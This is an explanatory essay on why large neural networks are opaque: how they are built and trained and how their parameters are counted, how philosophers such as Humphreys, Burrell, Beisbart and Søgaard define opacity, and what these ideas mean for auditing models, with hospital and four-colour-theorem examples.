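# Opacity in large machine learning models and the limits of inspecting them

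## What a large model consists of and what surveying it would involve

Computer scientists and philosophers call a machine learning model opaque when the people who use, study or build it do not know or understand important aspects of how it works. They use the word mainly for large neural networks, the kind of program behind current chatbots, image recognisers and coding assistants. Even the engineers who build these systems, and can measure how well they perform, generally cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output.

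Opacity is a practical problem for anyone who has to audit a model, that is, to determine systematically whether it has a stated property or fault. An auditor who cannot follow the model's workings has to test it on inputs, and can try only some of them. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of opacity, but they are all discussing the same object, a fixed arrangement of simple calculations and a very long list of numbers.

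### From one unit to a network

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small functions, called units or neurons. Each unit multiplies each input by a number, called that input's weight, then adds up the products and a further number called the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the total. One common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

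A unit with two inputs might have weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. For the inputs 2 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the unit outputs 0.7. For the inputs 0.2 and 1, the total is −0.7, so the unit outputs 0. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation, and it changes with the input. The weights and biases, which stay fixed after training, are the network's parameters, and people in the field often call all of them "weights".

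A layer is a set of units that operate in parallel, and the next layer takes their outputs as its inputs. Stacking layers is useful only because the activation function is nonlinear. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without the nonlinearity a hundred layers would be equivalent to one. The nonlinearity also means that a reader cannot multiply the layers together to see what the whole model does.

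An architecture specifies the number and size of a network's layers, how they connect, and which activation function they use. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that an architecture defines a set of networks with the same structure but different parameter values. Picking out one network from that set requires specifying its values. Here, a model is the architecture together with the values that training produced.

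### How training sets the parameters

Developers do not choose the values. They use a procedure called gradient descent, which goes roughly as follows.

1. The training program draws starting values for the parameters at random.
2. It runs the network on examples from the training data and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little.
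4. It shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes back to step 2 with new examples.

Each training step changes a weight w to w − ε × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and the learning rate ε sets the size of the step. Suppose the unit above should output 1 for the inputs 2 and 0.5, and the loss is the squared error. Its actual output of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09. The gradient is −1.2 for the first weight, −0.3 for the second and −0.6 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, the three parameters change to 0.62, −0.97 and 0.26, the output becomes 1.015, and the loss drops to about 0.0002.

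Three parameters are easy to follow, but in a full network, as Stein and Raidl stress, the gradient for any one weight depends on the current values across the network. Changing that weight also alters the gradients for the others. So no developer decides that a certain weight should be 0.62, and there is no recorded reason for that value.

A language model learns from text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. It is long out of date as a product but remains a convenient example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its dimensions in full. With a batch size of 3.2 million tokens, training on 300 billion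 tokens took roughly a hundred thousand updates, each of which adjusted the parameters throughout the network.

### Counting the parameters

GPT-3 is a transformer, the architecture that most language models use. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Each layer has an attention block, which lets the representation of one token draw on those of other tokens, and a feed-forward block, made of units like the one above, which processes each token's representation separately.

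*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the number of parameters in a transformer from its width and number of layers. Each layer's attention block has four square grids of weights, with sides equal to the model's width. Three prepare the comparison between tokens, and the fourth recombines the result. The feed-forward block usually has a middle stage four times as wide as the model, so the grids leading into and out of it together have as many parameters as eight more squares. A layer therefore has about 12 × width² parameters, and the whole model has about 12 × layers × width². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288.

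| Part of GPT-3 | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block, one layer | 4 × width² | 0.60 billion |
| Feed-forward block, one layer | 8 × width² | 1.21 billion |
| One whole layer | 12 × width² | 1.81 billion |
| All 96 layers | 12 × 96 × width² | 173.9 billion |

The published figure is 175.0 billion. Most of the difference arises because the approximation leaves out the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. These tables add about 0.6 billion with the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, and rounding accounts for nearly all the rest.

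Current models can be much larger. Mistral (2026), a French developer, reports a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, which it previewed in October 2026 and whose parameters anyone can download. The formula for GPT-3 does not apply to this model because it is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it has many alternative feed-forward blocks instead of one and uses only a few of them for any given token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, four of 128 experts are active at each step, plus one that is always active. About 52 billion parameters are therefore in use at any moment.

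Reading the parameters of Mistral Large 4 at one number a second, without a break, would take about 33,000 years. Its 52 billion active parameters alone would take about 1,650 years, but the selection of experts changes with the input, so a reader who wanted to understand the model in general would have to read the others too. GPT-3 would take about 5,500 years. Following a single run by hand would be no quicker. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 350 billion per token for GPT-3.

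Reading every number would not be enough to understand the model. A person with a perfect memory who finished the 33,000 years of reading could recite every parameter and still have no idea why the model answers one question well and another badly.

Learning something from a model does not always require reading every number in it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from a set of geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The mathematicians then calculated how sensitive the loss was to each measurement and found that three of them accounted for most of the network's success. This was enough to suggest a conjecture without going through the weights.

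### Architecture, parameters and vulnerabilities

Something is surveyable if a person can go through it and check it as a whole. Whether a large model is surveyable depends on the part or aspect in question.

A large model's architecture can usually be surveyed. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's in two paragraphs, mostly by reference to its predecessor GPT-2, and one row of a table. They trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and each gets a row of the same length. The largest has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its description is hardly longer. Secrecy is more often the obstacle than size, since many commercial developers do not publish the dimensions of their models.

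A model's architecture provides little information about what that particular model does. The same architecture can hold any set of parameter values, including the random ones from before training. Kaplan and colleagues also found that quite different layouts perform almost equally well. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

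A large model's parameters are complete, in the sense that together with the architecture they determine the output probabilities for every possible input, but they have no labels. Duede compares them with the coefficients of a simple linear regression, each of which belongs to a named variable, so a reader can see directly how the formula uses age or income, for example. A weight in the fortieth layer of a transformer connects one unnamed quantity to another. Duede calls the network's logic "largely semantically unintelligible", although every weight in it can be inspected.

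A vulnerability is a fact about a model's behaviour, namely that it gives wrong or harmful outputs on a certain kind of input. Often nobody has yet tried an input of that kind. The parameters determine this behaviour, but looking at them is not enough to see it, much as looking at the coefficients of a fifth-degree polynomial is not enough to see its roots.

Checking every input individually is also infeasible. GPT-3 takes up to 2,048 tokens at once, from a vocabulary of 50,257. There are about 10^47 possible inputs of only ten tokens, and the number of full-length inputs has more than 9,600 digits. To rule out a vulnerability, an auditor therefore has to reason about many inputs together, which becomes harder as networks get deeper.

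Whether we can inspect the model depends on which of these things we mean. The developer of GPT-3 could survey the architecture in an afternoon and look up any parameter, but neither would have produced a list of the model's vulnerabilities.

### The comparison with source code

Ordinary software can also be too large for one person to read, and its reviewers often miss vulnerabilities, so size alone does not set neural networks apart. Reading a program of thirty million lines at one line a second would take about a year. Most people would not have the patience for that, but a team could divide the work.

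The larger difference between a conventional program and a trained network is that somebody wrote each line of the program to do something. Variables and functions have names, comments may record the programmer's intentions, and a reviewer can often check one function against its purpose without considering the rest. If a program fails to check the length of an input, the missing check belongs at a particular place in the code. A trained network has no such place, since its behaviour on one input may depend on millions of weights that also affect its behaviour on other inputs.

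Neural networks have ordinary source code that reviewers can read. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Its authors teach such code to students, who come to understand it well. After training, the network has millions of weights, and the paper calls our current understanding of these "massively more shallow" than our understanding of the code.

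Those 100 lines of code describe how to train and run a network. What the network has learned is in its parameters, which a code review does not examine, so a reviewer who approved the code would also have approved it if the network had learned nothing or had learned the wrong thing.

### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's options depend first on what access the developer permits. Black-box access only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's parameters and activations, which makes it possible to look up any weight, record what each unit does on a chosen input, and compute gradients. The developer of a closed model has white-box access and can grant it to others.

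The two terms describe what someone is allowed to inspect, so "white-box" does not mean "transparent". Duede quotes the philosopher Kathleen Creel for the view that inputs and outputs alone are not a sufficient basis for explaining an opaque system. However, his own remark about unintelligible logic concerns a network whose weights can all be read. White-box access makes the weights available, but they are still unlabeled.

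A model's published parameters do not include everything that affects its behaviour. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists downloadable parameters for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, but no training code, research paper or datasheet. Anyone could examine the finished values, but not how the company produced them.

Researchers who have permission to inspect a model also need hardware that can run it. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the newer model takes up about 610 gigabytes even when compressed and that Mistral specifies four data-centre processors to run it, so white-box work on the official version can't be done on a laptop.

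## What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers of science were writing about opacity before deep learning became common, mostly the opacity of computer simulations such as climate models. The central definition comes from Paul Humphreys, and people now routinely apply it to AI. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, writes that "Humphreys opacity" is in the news because a "glassbox" AI, one whose internal processes people can see and interpret, seems so hard to achieve.

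An example helps distinguish the definitions of opacity. Suppose a hospital buys a neural network that takes in a patient's record, including age, blood results and earlier admissions, and outputs the probability that the patient will be readmitted within thirty days of going home. The network has fifty million parameters, which the vendor does not let the hospital see. It did well when the vendor tested it on past patients. A doctor sees a probability of 81 per cent for a patient who seems perfectly well and wants to know why.

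### Humphreys' definition

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) He adds that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to include.

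Opacity is defined relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque to one person and not to another, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more. Suppose the hospital had instead used a scoring rule with a list of ten items, such as two points for being over 75 and three for an admission in the past year. The rule would be opaque to a doctor who had never seen it, but only until a colleague showed her the list.

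Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. The hospital's network seems to qualify. At two operations per parameter, one prediction takes about a hundred million operations, and a doctor who did one operation a second without stopping would need more than three years. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are like this because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

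Reproducing a calculation is different from understanding it, though. A thousand clerks, each doing one operation a second, could finish the network's arithmetic in a little over a day. Between them they would have seen every operation and confirmed the 81 per cent, but none of them could tell the doctor why the patient's risk was high. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it.

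Humphreys had already described two ways opacity can arise in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a process may be too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link its inputs to its outputs. The hospital's network is certainly too fast to follow. Whether it also lacks an explicit algorithm depends on what counts as an algorithm. The file of weights specifies the arithmetic exactly, but it contains no rule that anyone would recognise as being about patients.

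### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

The worry about calculations too long for anyone to check predates Humphreys' definition of opacity. Philosophers began to argue about it in earnest in 1979, over the proof of the four-color theorem, a result about coloring maps.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. It works by contradiction, as Secco and Pereira explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017). If any maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that this map must contain at least one configuration from a certain list, and that every configuration on the list is "reducible", which means that a map containing it cannot be the smallest one that needs five colours. So no map needs five colours.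 The list had more than a thousand entries, and only a computer could get through them. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) puts the number of cases at 1,834 and the running time at over a month.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Traditional proofs are convincing, can be written out in a formal system, and are surveyable. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) quotes his definition of a surveyable proof as one that "can be definitively checked by members of the mathematical community", by hand. Nobody could check the 1977 proof that way, so anyone who accepts it also relies on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results. That claim is about a piece of equipment, and pure reasoning cannot establish it. Tymoczko concluded that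 mathematicians know the theorem in roughly the way that scientists know the result of an experiment.

Secco and Pereira complain that he used the word "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step or doing the calculations by hand. They borrow a distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. The thousand clerks could survey the hospital network's calculation locally, but nobody would have surveyed it globally.

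Paul Teller and Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion. Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, since a mathematician's argument does not become a new kind of argument because some reader can't follow it. Burge compared the computer with memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma uses it without first running experiments on the reliability of her memory. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely in the same way on a program that carried out their reasoning, so long as they had no reason to think it had gone wrong.

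Duede and Davey accept Burge's answer for the 1977 program but do not think it extends to trained networks. Appel and Haken always knew what their program was doing, even though they could not check all of it. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who instead trains a network to tell whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines, which can stand for a map) can be coloured with four colours. In tests, the network never makes a mistake. She then runs it on the 1,834 cases, and after about a minute it classifies them all as four-colourable. Its record gives her some reason to believe the result, but she cannot say that it did her reasoning for her, because nobody knows what procedure it followed.

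Duede and Davey describe the weights of such a network as "available to inspection (though not surveyable)". They do not call the training procedure opaque, so the hospital's vendor could know exactly how it trained the risk model and still be unable to say what procedure the model follows.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Humphreys' definition does not separate the different reasons people can lack knowledge of a process. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). The first is secrecy, where a company or public body keeps the workings of a system to itself, perhaps to protect its business. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning itself. Training optimises a huge number of parameters together, and the result does not fit the scale on which people reason or the meanings they look for.

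The hospital has all of these problems. The vendor withholds the parameters. The doctor could not interpret them anyway, because she has never studied neural networks. Even the vendor's engineers, who have both the parameters and the expertise, could not tell her why this patient scored 81 per cent.

The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell does not define opacity, and it treats her mismatch as a variant of Humphreys' notion. Strictly, his weaker definition also covers secrecy and lack of skill, since a doctor from whom the vendor withholds information does not know the relevant elements either. Essential opacity is narrower because it depends on the knower's nature. The doctor could take a course and the vendor could publish its file, so only the mismatch is a candidate for essential opacity.

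### Algorithm, code and run

Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A program is algorithmically transparent to someone who knows what procedure it follows, and structurally transparent to someone who can see how the code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine.

Duede and Davey consider Appel and Haken's program both algorithmically and structurally transparent. They think trained networks often have neither kind of transparency, because people can't trace a network's procedure in its code if nobody knows what that procedure is. The vendor's engineers are in this position, since their code contains no rule about kidney function or age.

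Run transparency is easier to overlook and may matter more to the doctor. Suppose the laboratory's computer failed to send one blood result, the hospital's software entered a zero in its place, and the network calculated the patient's risk from that false value. An engineer with a log of the actual inputs could find the error in a few minutes without understanding the network. But the log would provide only part of what Creel means by run transparency, because it would not show that the machine had carried out all hundred million operations correctly.

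### How a network learned and what it learned

Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity, which Greif discusses in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A network is h-opaque if an observer has no insight into how it learned and how it operates, and w-opaque if the observer has no insight into what it learned from the data.

Suppose the hospital's network relies heavily on the time of day when a doctor ordered a blood test, because doctors tend to order tests at three in the morning only for patients who worry them. A researcher could know everything about gradient descent and never suspect this. She could also discover it while knowing very little about training, by hiding the times from the network and seeing how much worse its predictions became, though only if she thought to check the times. So progress on one kind of opacity need not bring progress on the other.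 Greif likewise calls them partly independent.

The answer to a what-question can show that a network relies on the wrong information. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies medical images as cancer or non-cancer by using non-medical information included in them by mistake. Boge thinks that w-opacity sets machine learning apart from older computer models. Scientists who write a climate simulation start from their own description of the climate, whereas the developers of a network start from data and have to find out afterwards what the network learned. Anders Søgaard has since proposed another distinction, between inference-opacity, which concerns why an input leads to an output, and training-opacity, which concerns how the training data led to the parameters.

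### How a fully specified function can be opaque

A sceptic could object that few things are less mysterious than a neural network. It is a mathematical function, the vendor has a file with every parameter, and anyone with that file can compute its output for any patient. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss a related argument by Erasmus and colleagues, who say that one can regard a network as a system of causes and effects, so that its outputs already have a causal explanation, though one that is very hard to understand. Beisbart and Räz are not convinced, because computer scientists work hard at making networks explainable, which suggests that explanations are not so easy to obtain.

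The sceptic is right about the arithmetic, and Duede and Davey grant that a network is transparent in a "numerically trivial sense". But the doctor still lacks a description in terms of patients and illnesses. Greif suggests two reasons why the arithmetic does not supply one. The first is complexity, because the simple operations interact in too many ways for anyone to follow. The second is what he calls universality. A computer uses the same few operations to model anything, so the individual operations do not resemble anything in the world. He says that one brushstroke in a painting may depict an object, while a letter of the alphabet has no meaning of its own and only helps to spell words that do. Like the letter, a weight of 0.62 in the hospital's network has no meaning of its own. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, likewise observe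 that machine learning models, unlike most scientific models, contain no explicit representations of physical quantities.

Universality can't fully explain opacity, however. The hospital's computer could run the ten-item scoring rule with the same kind of additions it uses for the network, and everybody on the ward would still understand the rule, because it has only ten items and a person chose and named each one.

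Humphreys later moved in this direction. According to Beisbart and Räz, he came to call deep networks "representationally opaque", meaning that they do not represent their subject in a way that people can explicitly scrutinise or understand. He worried that such systems might push human scientists out of science. Ratti considers this too pessimistic because scientists keep control of important parts of machine learning that Humphreys neglected. People at the hospital, for instance, would still choose what the network predicts and how accurate it must be before anyone uses it. Those choices give them real control, but the doctor still would not know how the network arrived at 81 per cent.

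### A property of the model or of someone's situation

Greif argues that opacity is better understood as a relation between a process and a person in a particular situation than as a property of the model, like its size. People differ in what they know and what they want to know. On his reading, even essential opacity lasts only as long as the people concerned have no realistic way around their limits. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, also hold that the meaning of "opacity" depends on the context, who is using the system, and what they are using it for.

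In the hospital example, the doctor wants to know whether to send one patient home. An auditor may want to know whether the network underestimates the risk for patients with very short records, and could find out by comparing predictions with outcomes for a few thousand of them. Neither would have much use for the other's answer, although they are asking about the same network.

However, philosophers and engineers often call things opaque without saying to whom, and this usage seems to make sense. Beisbart proposes that in such cases the word means "opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability". This removes most of the disagreement. The network has fifty million unnamed weights regardless of who inspects it, but whether anyone can make sense of them also depends on the reader, just as whether a box is too heavy to lift depends on who is lifting it. We can still call the network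 opaque for short, but an audit report should say who was unable to find out what.

### Missing knowledge or difficult understanding

Beisbart's main objection to Humphreys is that it is unclear what knowledge the person is supposed to lack. To know an element of a process, the doctor might need to know that a certain multiplication takes place, what it is for, what its result is, or whether the result is correct.

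He also finds "epistemically relevant" unclear, and argues that it leads to a dilemma. If we divide a computation into large pieces, such as "the network's third layer processes the record", the pieces are plausibly relevant, but there are few of them and a person can know something about each. If we divide it into small pieces, such as single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the process does not count as opaque. Defining the relevant elements as the ones the person cares about does not help, because then nothing in the network would be opaque to a doctor who took no interest in it.

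Juan Durán and Nico Formanek repaired the definition by going back to Tymoczko. In their version, a process is opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of the justification it provides. Beisbart agrees that this avoids the dilemma, since nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however they divide it up. But he considers the definition too narrow. If the thousand clerks checked every step, the calculation would no longer be opaque in this sense, yet the doctor would be as puzzled as before.

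His own proposal is that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. One advantage is that it allows comparisons. The scoring rule is less opaque than the network, and a network in which researchers have identified a few important features is less opaque than one in which they have identified none. However, the proposal sets no threshold at which a model becomes opaque, and it groups together difficulties that have different causes.

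In a later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) collects statements about opacity from scientists and others who comment on machine learning. The statements describe trouble in achieving various things, including accurate prediction of what a model will do. He treats these troubles as symptoms and asks whether Humphreys' opacity explains them. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and explains part of the trouble. Another cause is that researchers lack informative descriptions of models at a higher level than the arithmetic. He leaves open whether "opacity" should name all the symptoms or one especially important cause.

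For auditing, the broad use of the term seems more practical, because an auditor usually sees the symptoms before anybody knows the cause. The causes must still be distinguished later, because they need different remedies.

### What disclosure would cure

People most often propose disclosure as the remedy. Suppose a court ordered the vendor to give the hospital all its parameters, code, training data and logs. The table shows how this would affect each kind of opacity.

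| Kind of opacity | After full disclosure |
|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell) | Cured |
| Lack of technical skill (Burrell) | Remains for the doctor, but she could study or ask an expert |
| Mismatch of scale and meaning (Burrell) | Remains, even for experts |
| No algorithmic transparency (Creel) | Remains, because the vendor does not know the procedure either |
| No structural transparency (Creel) | The code becomes readable, but shows no procedure for assessing patients |
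| No run transparency (Creel) | Partly cured, since logs can show the inputs and the software version |
| How the network learned (Boge) | The training method becomes known, but not why it led to these weights |
| What the network learned (Boge) | Remains at first, but researchers can now investigate it |

According to Beisbart and Räz, the remaining problem is that scientists cannot easily match the activity of a network's neurons to features they recognise in the data. A law requiring the vendor to publish the model's weights would therefore end the secrecy, but the doctor would still not have her explanation.

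Disclosure would still help. If the hospital had only the risk scores, it could not tell whether the vendor was hiding the reason for the 81 per cent or had never known it. The logs and parameters would let the hospital's own experts quickly rule out a missing blood result and then start testing what the network responds to.

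## Which properties of a network make it opaque

Since disclosure would leave the hospital's network opaque, its engineers might try to change the network itself. They could round every weight to one of two values, for instance, or make the activation functions linear. Whether this would help depends on which property makes the network opaque. Søgaard (2023), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five properties that other authors have proposed:

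- size, meaning the number of parameters
- continuity, meaning that the network computes with continuous quantities and not with symbols or yes/no values
- nonlinearity, which comes from the activation functions
- instrumentality, meaning that the parameters have no defined meaning
- incrementality, meaning that training adjusts the parameters on one small batch of examples after another, in a particular order.

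For each property, he asks whether it is sufficient for each of two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts inspecting it cannot say why, in general, it gives the output it does for an input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameter values. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

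Søgaard's distinction resembles Boge's, but he suspects a subtle difference. People commonly attribute inference-opacity to other methods as well as deep networks, whereas Boge applies w-opacity, which concerns what a model learned, only to deep networks. Other authors have adopted Søgaard's definitions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds a subtype of inference-opacity called "update opacity", which occurs when users cannot tell why a new version of a model treats an input differently from the old one.

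### Adding one property to a transparent model

To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard adds only that property to a model that people consider transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. One of his reviewers recognised this as Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single respect. Removing the property from an opaque network would not be a reliable test if opacity has several sources, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons.

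He uses two kinds of transparent model. One is the decision tree, a series of nested questions learned from data. His example tree splits objects by colour and then by shape, putting red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other.

A Naive Bayes classifier weighs each piece of evidence separately. Suppose it sorts film reviews, and "superb" makes up 0.06 per cent of the words in positive training reviews and 0.01 per cent in negative ones. Each "superb" in a new review then multiplies the odds that the review is positive by six. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so in effect the model gives every word a score and adds up the scores. A person can apply a small model of this kind by hand, and can usually calculate its parameters from the training data by hand too.

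### Size

Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, and he illustrates this with film reviews of increasing length. A positive review of 100 words might contain eight positive words and four negative ones, and a reader can explain the result by saying that those eight outweigh the four. In a review of 5,000 words, the same proportions give 400 positive words and 200 negative ones, and nobody can keep 600 words in mind. Sometimes a few words are enough to determine the result, but many problems have no such sparse solution. A decision tree with thousands of nested conditions would also be too large for a reader to follow.

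He adds that it can be hard to decide whether two networks compute the same function. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the outputs unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. This supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because sorting the units of both networks by their biases will usually reveal quickly whether one is a shuffled copy of the other. It is harder to recognize when two networks with different weights happen to behave alike, and the number of orderings is only part of that difficulty.

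Size alone does not make a model training-opaque. In a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters, each parameter still comes from a count, so someone who wonders why "superb" has its score can go back to the training reviews and count the word.

### The other four properties

Continuity does not by itself make a model opaque, since a small Naive Bayes model computes with probabilities and is transparent. Søgaard uses a decision tree to answer the objection that probabilities are a special case because people are used to them. The tree can test whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15 without puzzling anybody, though height and age are both continuous. So rounding the hospital network's weights to two values would not make it transparent.

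Small decision trees are nonlinear and transparent, which rules out nonlinearity as the source of opacity. Søgaard compares the most common activation function to a simple tax system, in which a new rule applies above a threshold. He also works through two such functions in a row. The first is f = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and f = x otherwise. The second is g = 4f + 3 if f is above 15, and g = x otherwise. So g is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A long chain would be harder to follow, but he attributes that to its length, and so to size.

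He gives a similar answer about parameters without defined meaning. A unit inside a network can stand for a combination of inputs, much as "mass" stands for volume times density, and a small decision tree that splits on mass is still easy to understand. A unit that combines thousands of inputs is hard to understand, but he again thinks the cause is the number of inputs, not the lack of a defined meaning.

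Incrementality makes even a network with only two parameters training-opaque. Thousands or millions of training examples have affected each parameter, the final values may depend on the order of the examples, and developers often do not record that order.

Incrementality does not produce inference-opacity, though. The random starting values of an untrained network could, by an enormous coincidence, equal the final values of a trained one. The two networks would be identical, so they would be equally hard to explain, even though only one had been trained.

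| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without defined meaning | No | No |
| Training in small ordered batches | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result for every order |

The exception in the last row covers methods such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time but ends with the same tree whatever order the examples come in.

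The five properties are not the only possible sources of opacity. Søgaard says in a footnote that k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, is training-opaque because its result depends on randomly chosen starting points. Stein and Raidl likewise count feedback during training and sensitivity to the starting weights among the sources of opacity in learning.

### Size or interaction

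The table's most disputable verdict is the one on size. Søgaard expects many machine learning researchers to deny that a Naive Bayes model with a billion parameters is opaque, because they could go through the parameters one at a time. He answers that nobody could hold all the relevant words in short-term memory. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the same standard. But short-term memory holds only a handful of items, so a long shopping list would also be opaque by this standard.

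A person can also explain a sum without remembering every item in it. Because Naive Bayes only adds up scores, a reader of the 5,000-word review can group the words by topic. She might report that the words about acting add 40 points, the words about the plot subtract 15, and the rest add 5. These subtotals are exact. Accountants explain a company's loss in the same way, without remembering every transaction.

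The subtotals work because the words do not interact. "Superb" adds the same amount whatever else the review contains. In a neural network, the effect of "good" can depend on whether "not" comes before it, so there may be no fixed amount to add to the "acting" subtotal. Duede also connects opacity with interaction, saying that people cannot generally comprehend how a trained network's parts interact and contribute to its outputs.

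A decision tree's arrangement also affects how opaque it is. A million conditions nested in a single chain would be hopeless to follow. But in a balanced tree with about a million endpoints, any one input passes through only twenty conditions, so a reader could explain each output in twenty steps.

According to Søgaard, the philosopher John Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, though perhaps not all at once. Zerilli thinks linear models remain intelligible however large they get. Søgaard objects that linearity is the wrong criterion. The rule "report 'confident' if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2" is nonlinear but easy to understand.

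Søgaard is right about linearity, but the distinction between intelligible and fathomable models survives if we base it on interaction instead. The huge Naive Bayes model is then intelligible but not fathomable. It is a counterexample to Søgaard's claim about size unless saying why "in general" requires grasping the whole model at once. An auditor rarely needs to grasp the whole model. If she wants to know whether it marks down reviews that mention a certain actor, she can look up the actor's name.

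Søgaard grants that the dependencies between a network's parameters add to its complexity, and that deeper networks have more of these dependencies. He also notes that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. But he thinks the number of elements is what makes a model opaque. A product of waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers, but people can understand either one if it has only a few elements.

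### A network with 432 parameters

Søgaard proposes what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis: "No small models are inference-opaque." He found no counterexample in the literature but does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of inference opacity.

A possible counterexample has since appeared in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026 for researchers to try to understand. The networks ARC studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and indicate the position of the second-largest.

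| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The network with 10 parameters is linear within each of a few regions of possible inputs, and ARC checked the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this was impractical for the network with 432 parameters. For that network, ARC looked for units whose activations it could describe, and worked out five of the 16. One of these roughly tracks the largest number before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not fully explain them.

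A Naive Bayes model with 432 word scores would fit on a few pages, and hardly anyone would call it opaque. The two models have the same number of parameters, so by Søgaard's own method, something other than size must explain the difference in opacity.

He could reply that 432 interacting parameters are too many to count as small. He never sets a threshold, and ARC's difficulties did increase with size. But if we call a model large whenever we fail to understand it, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

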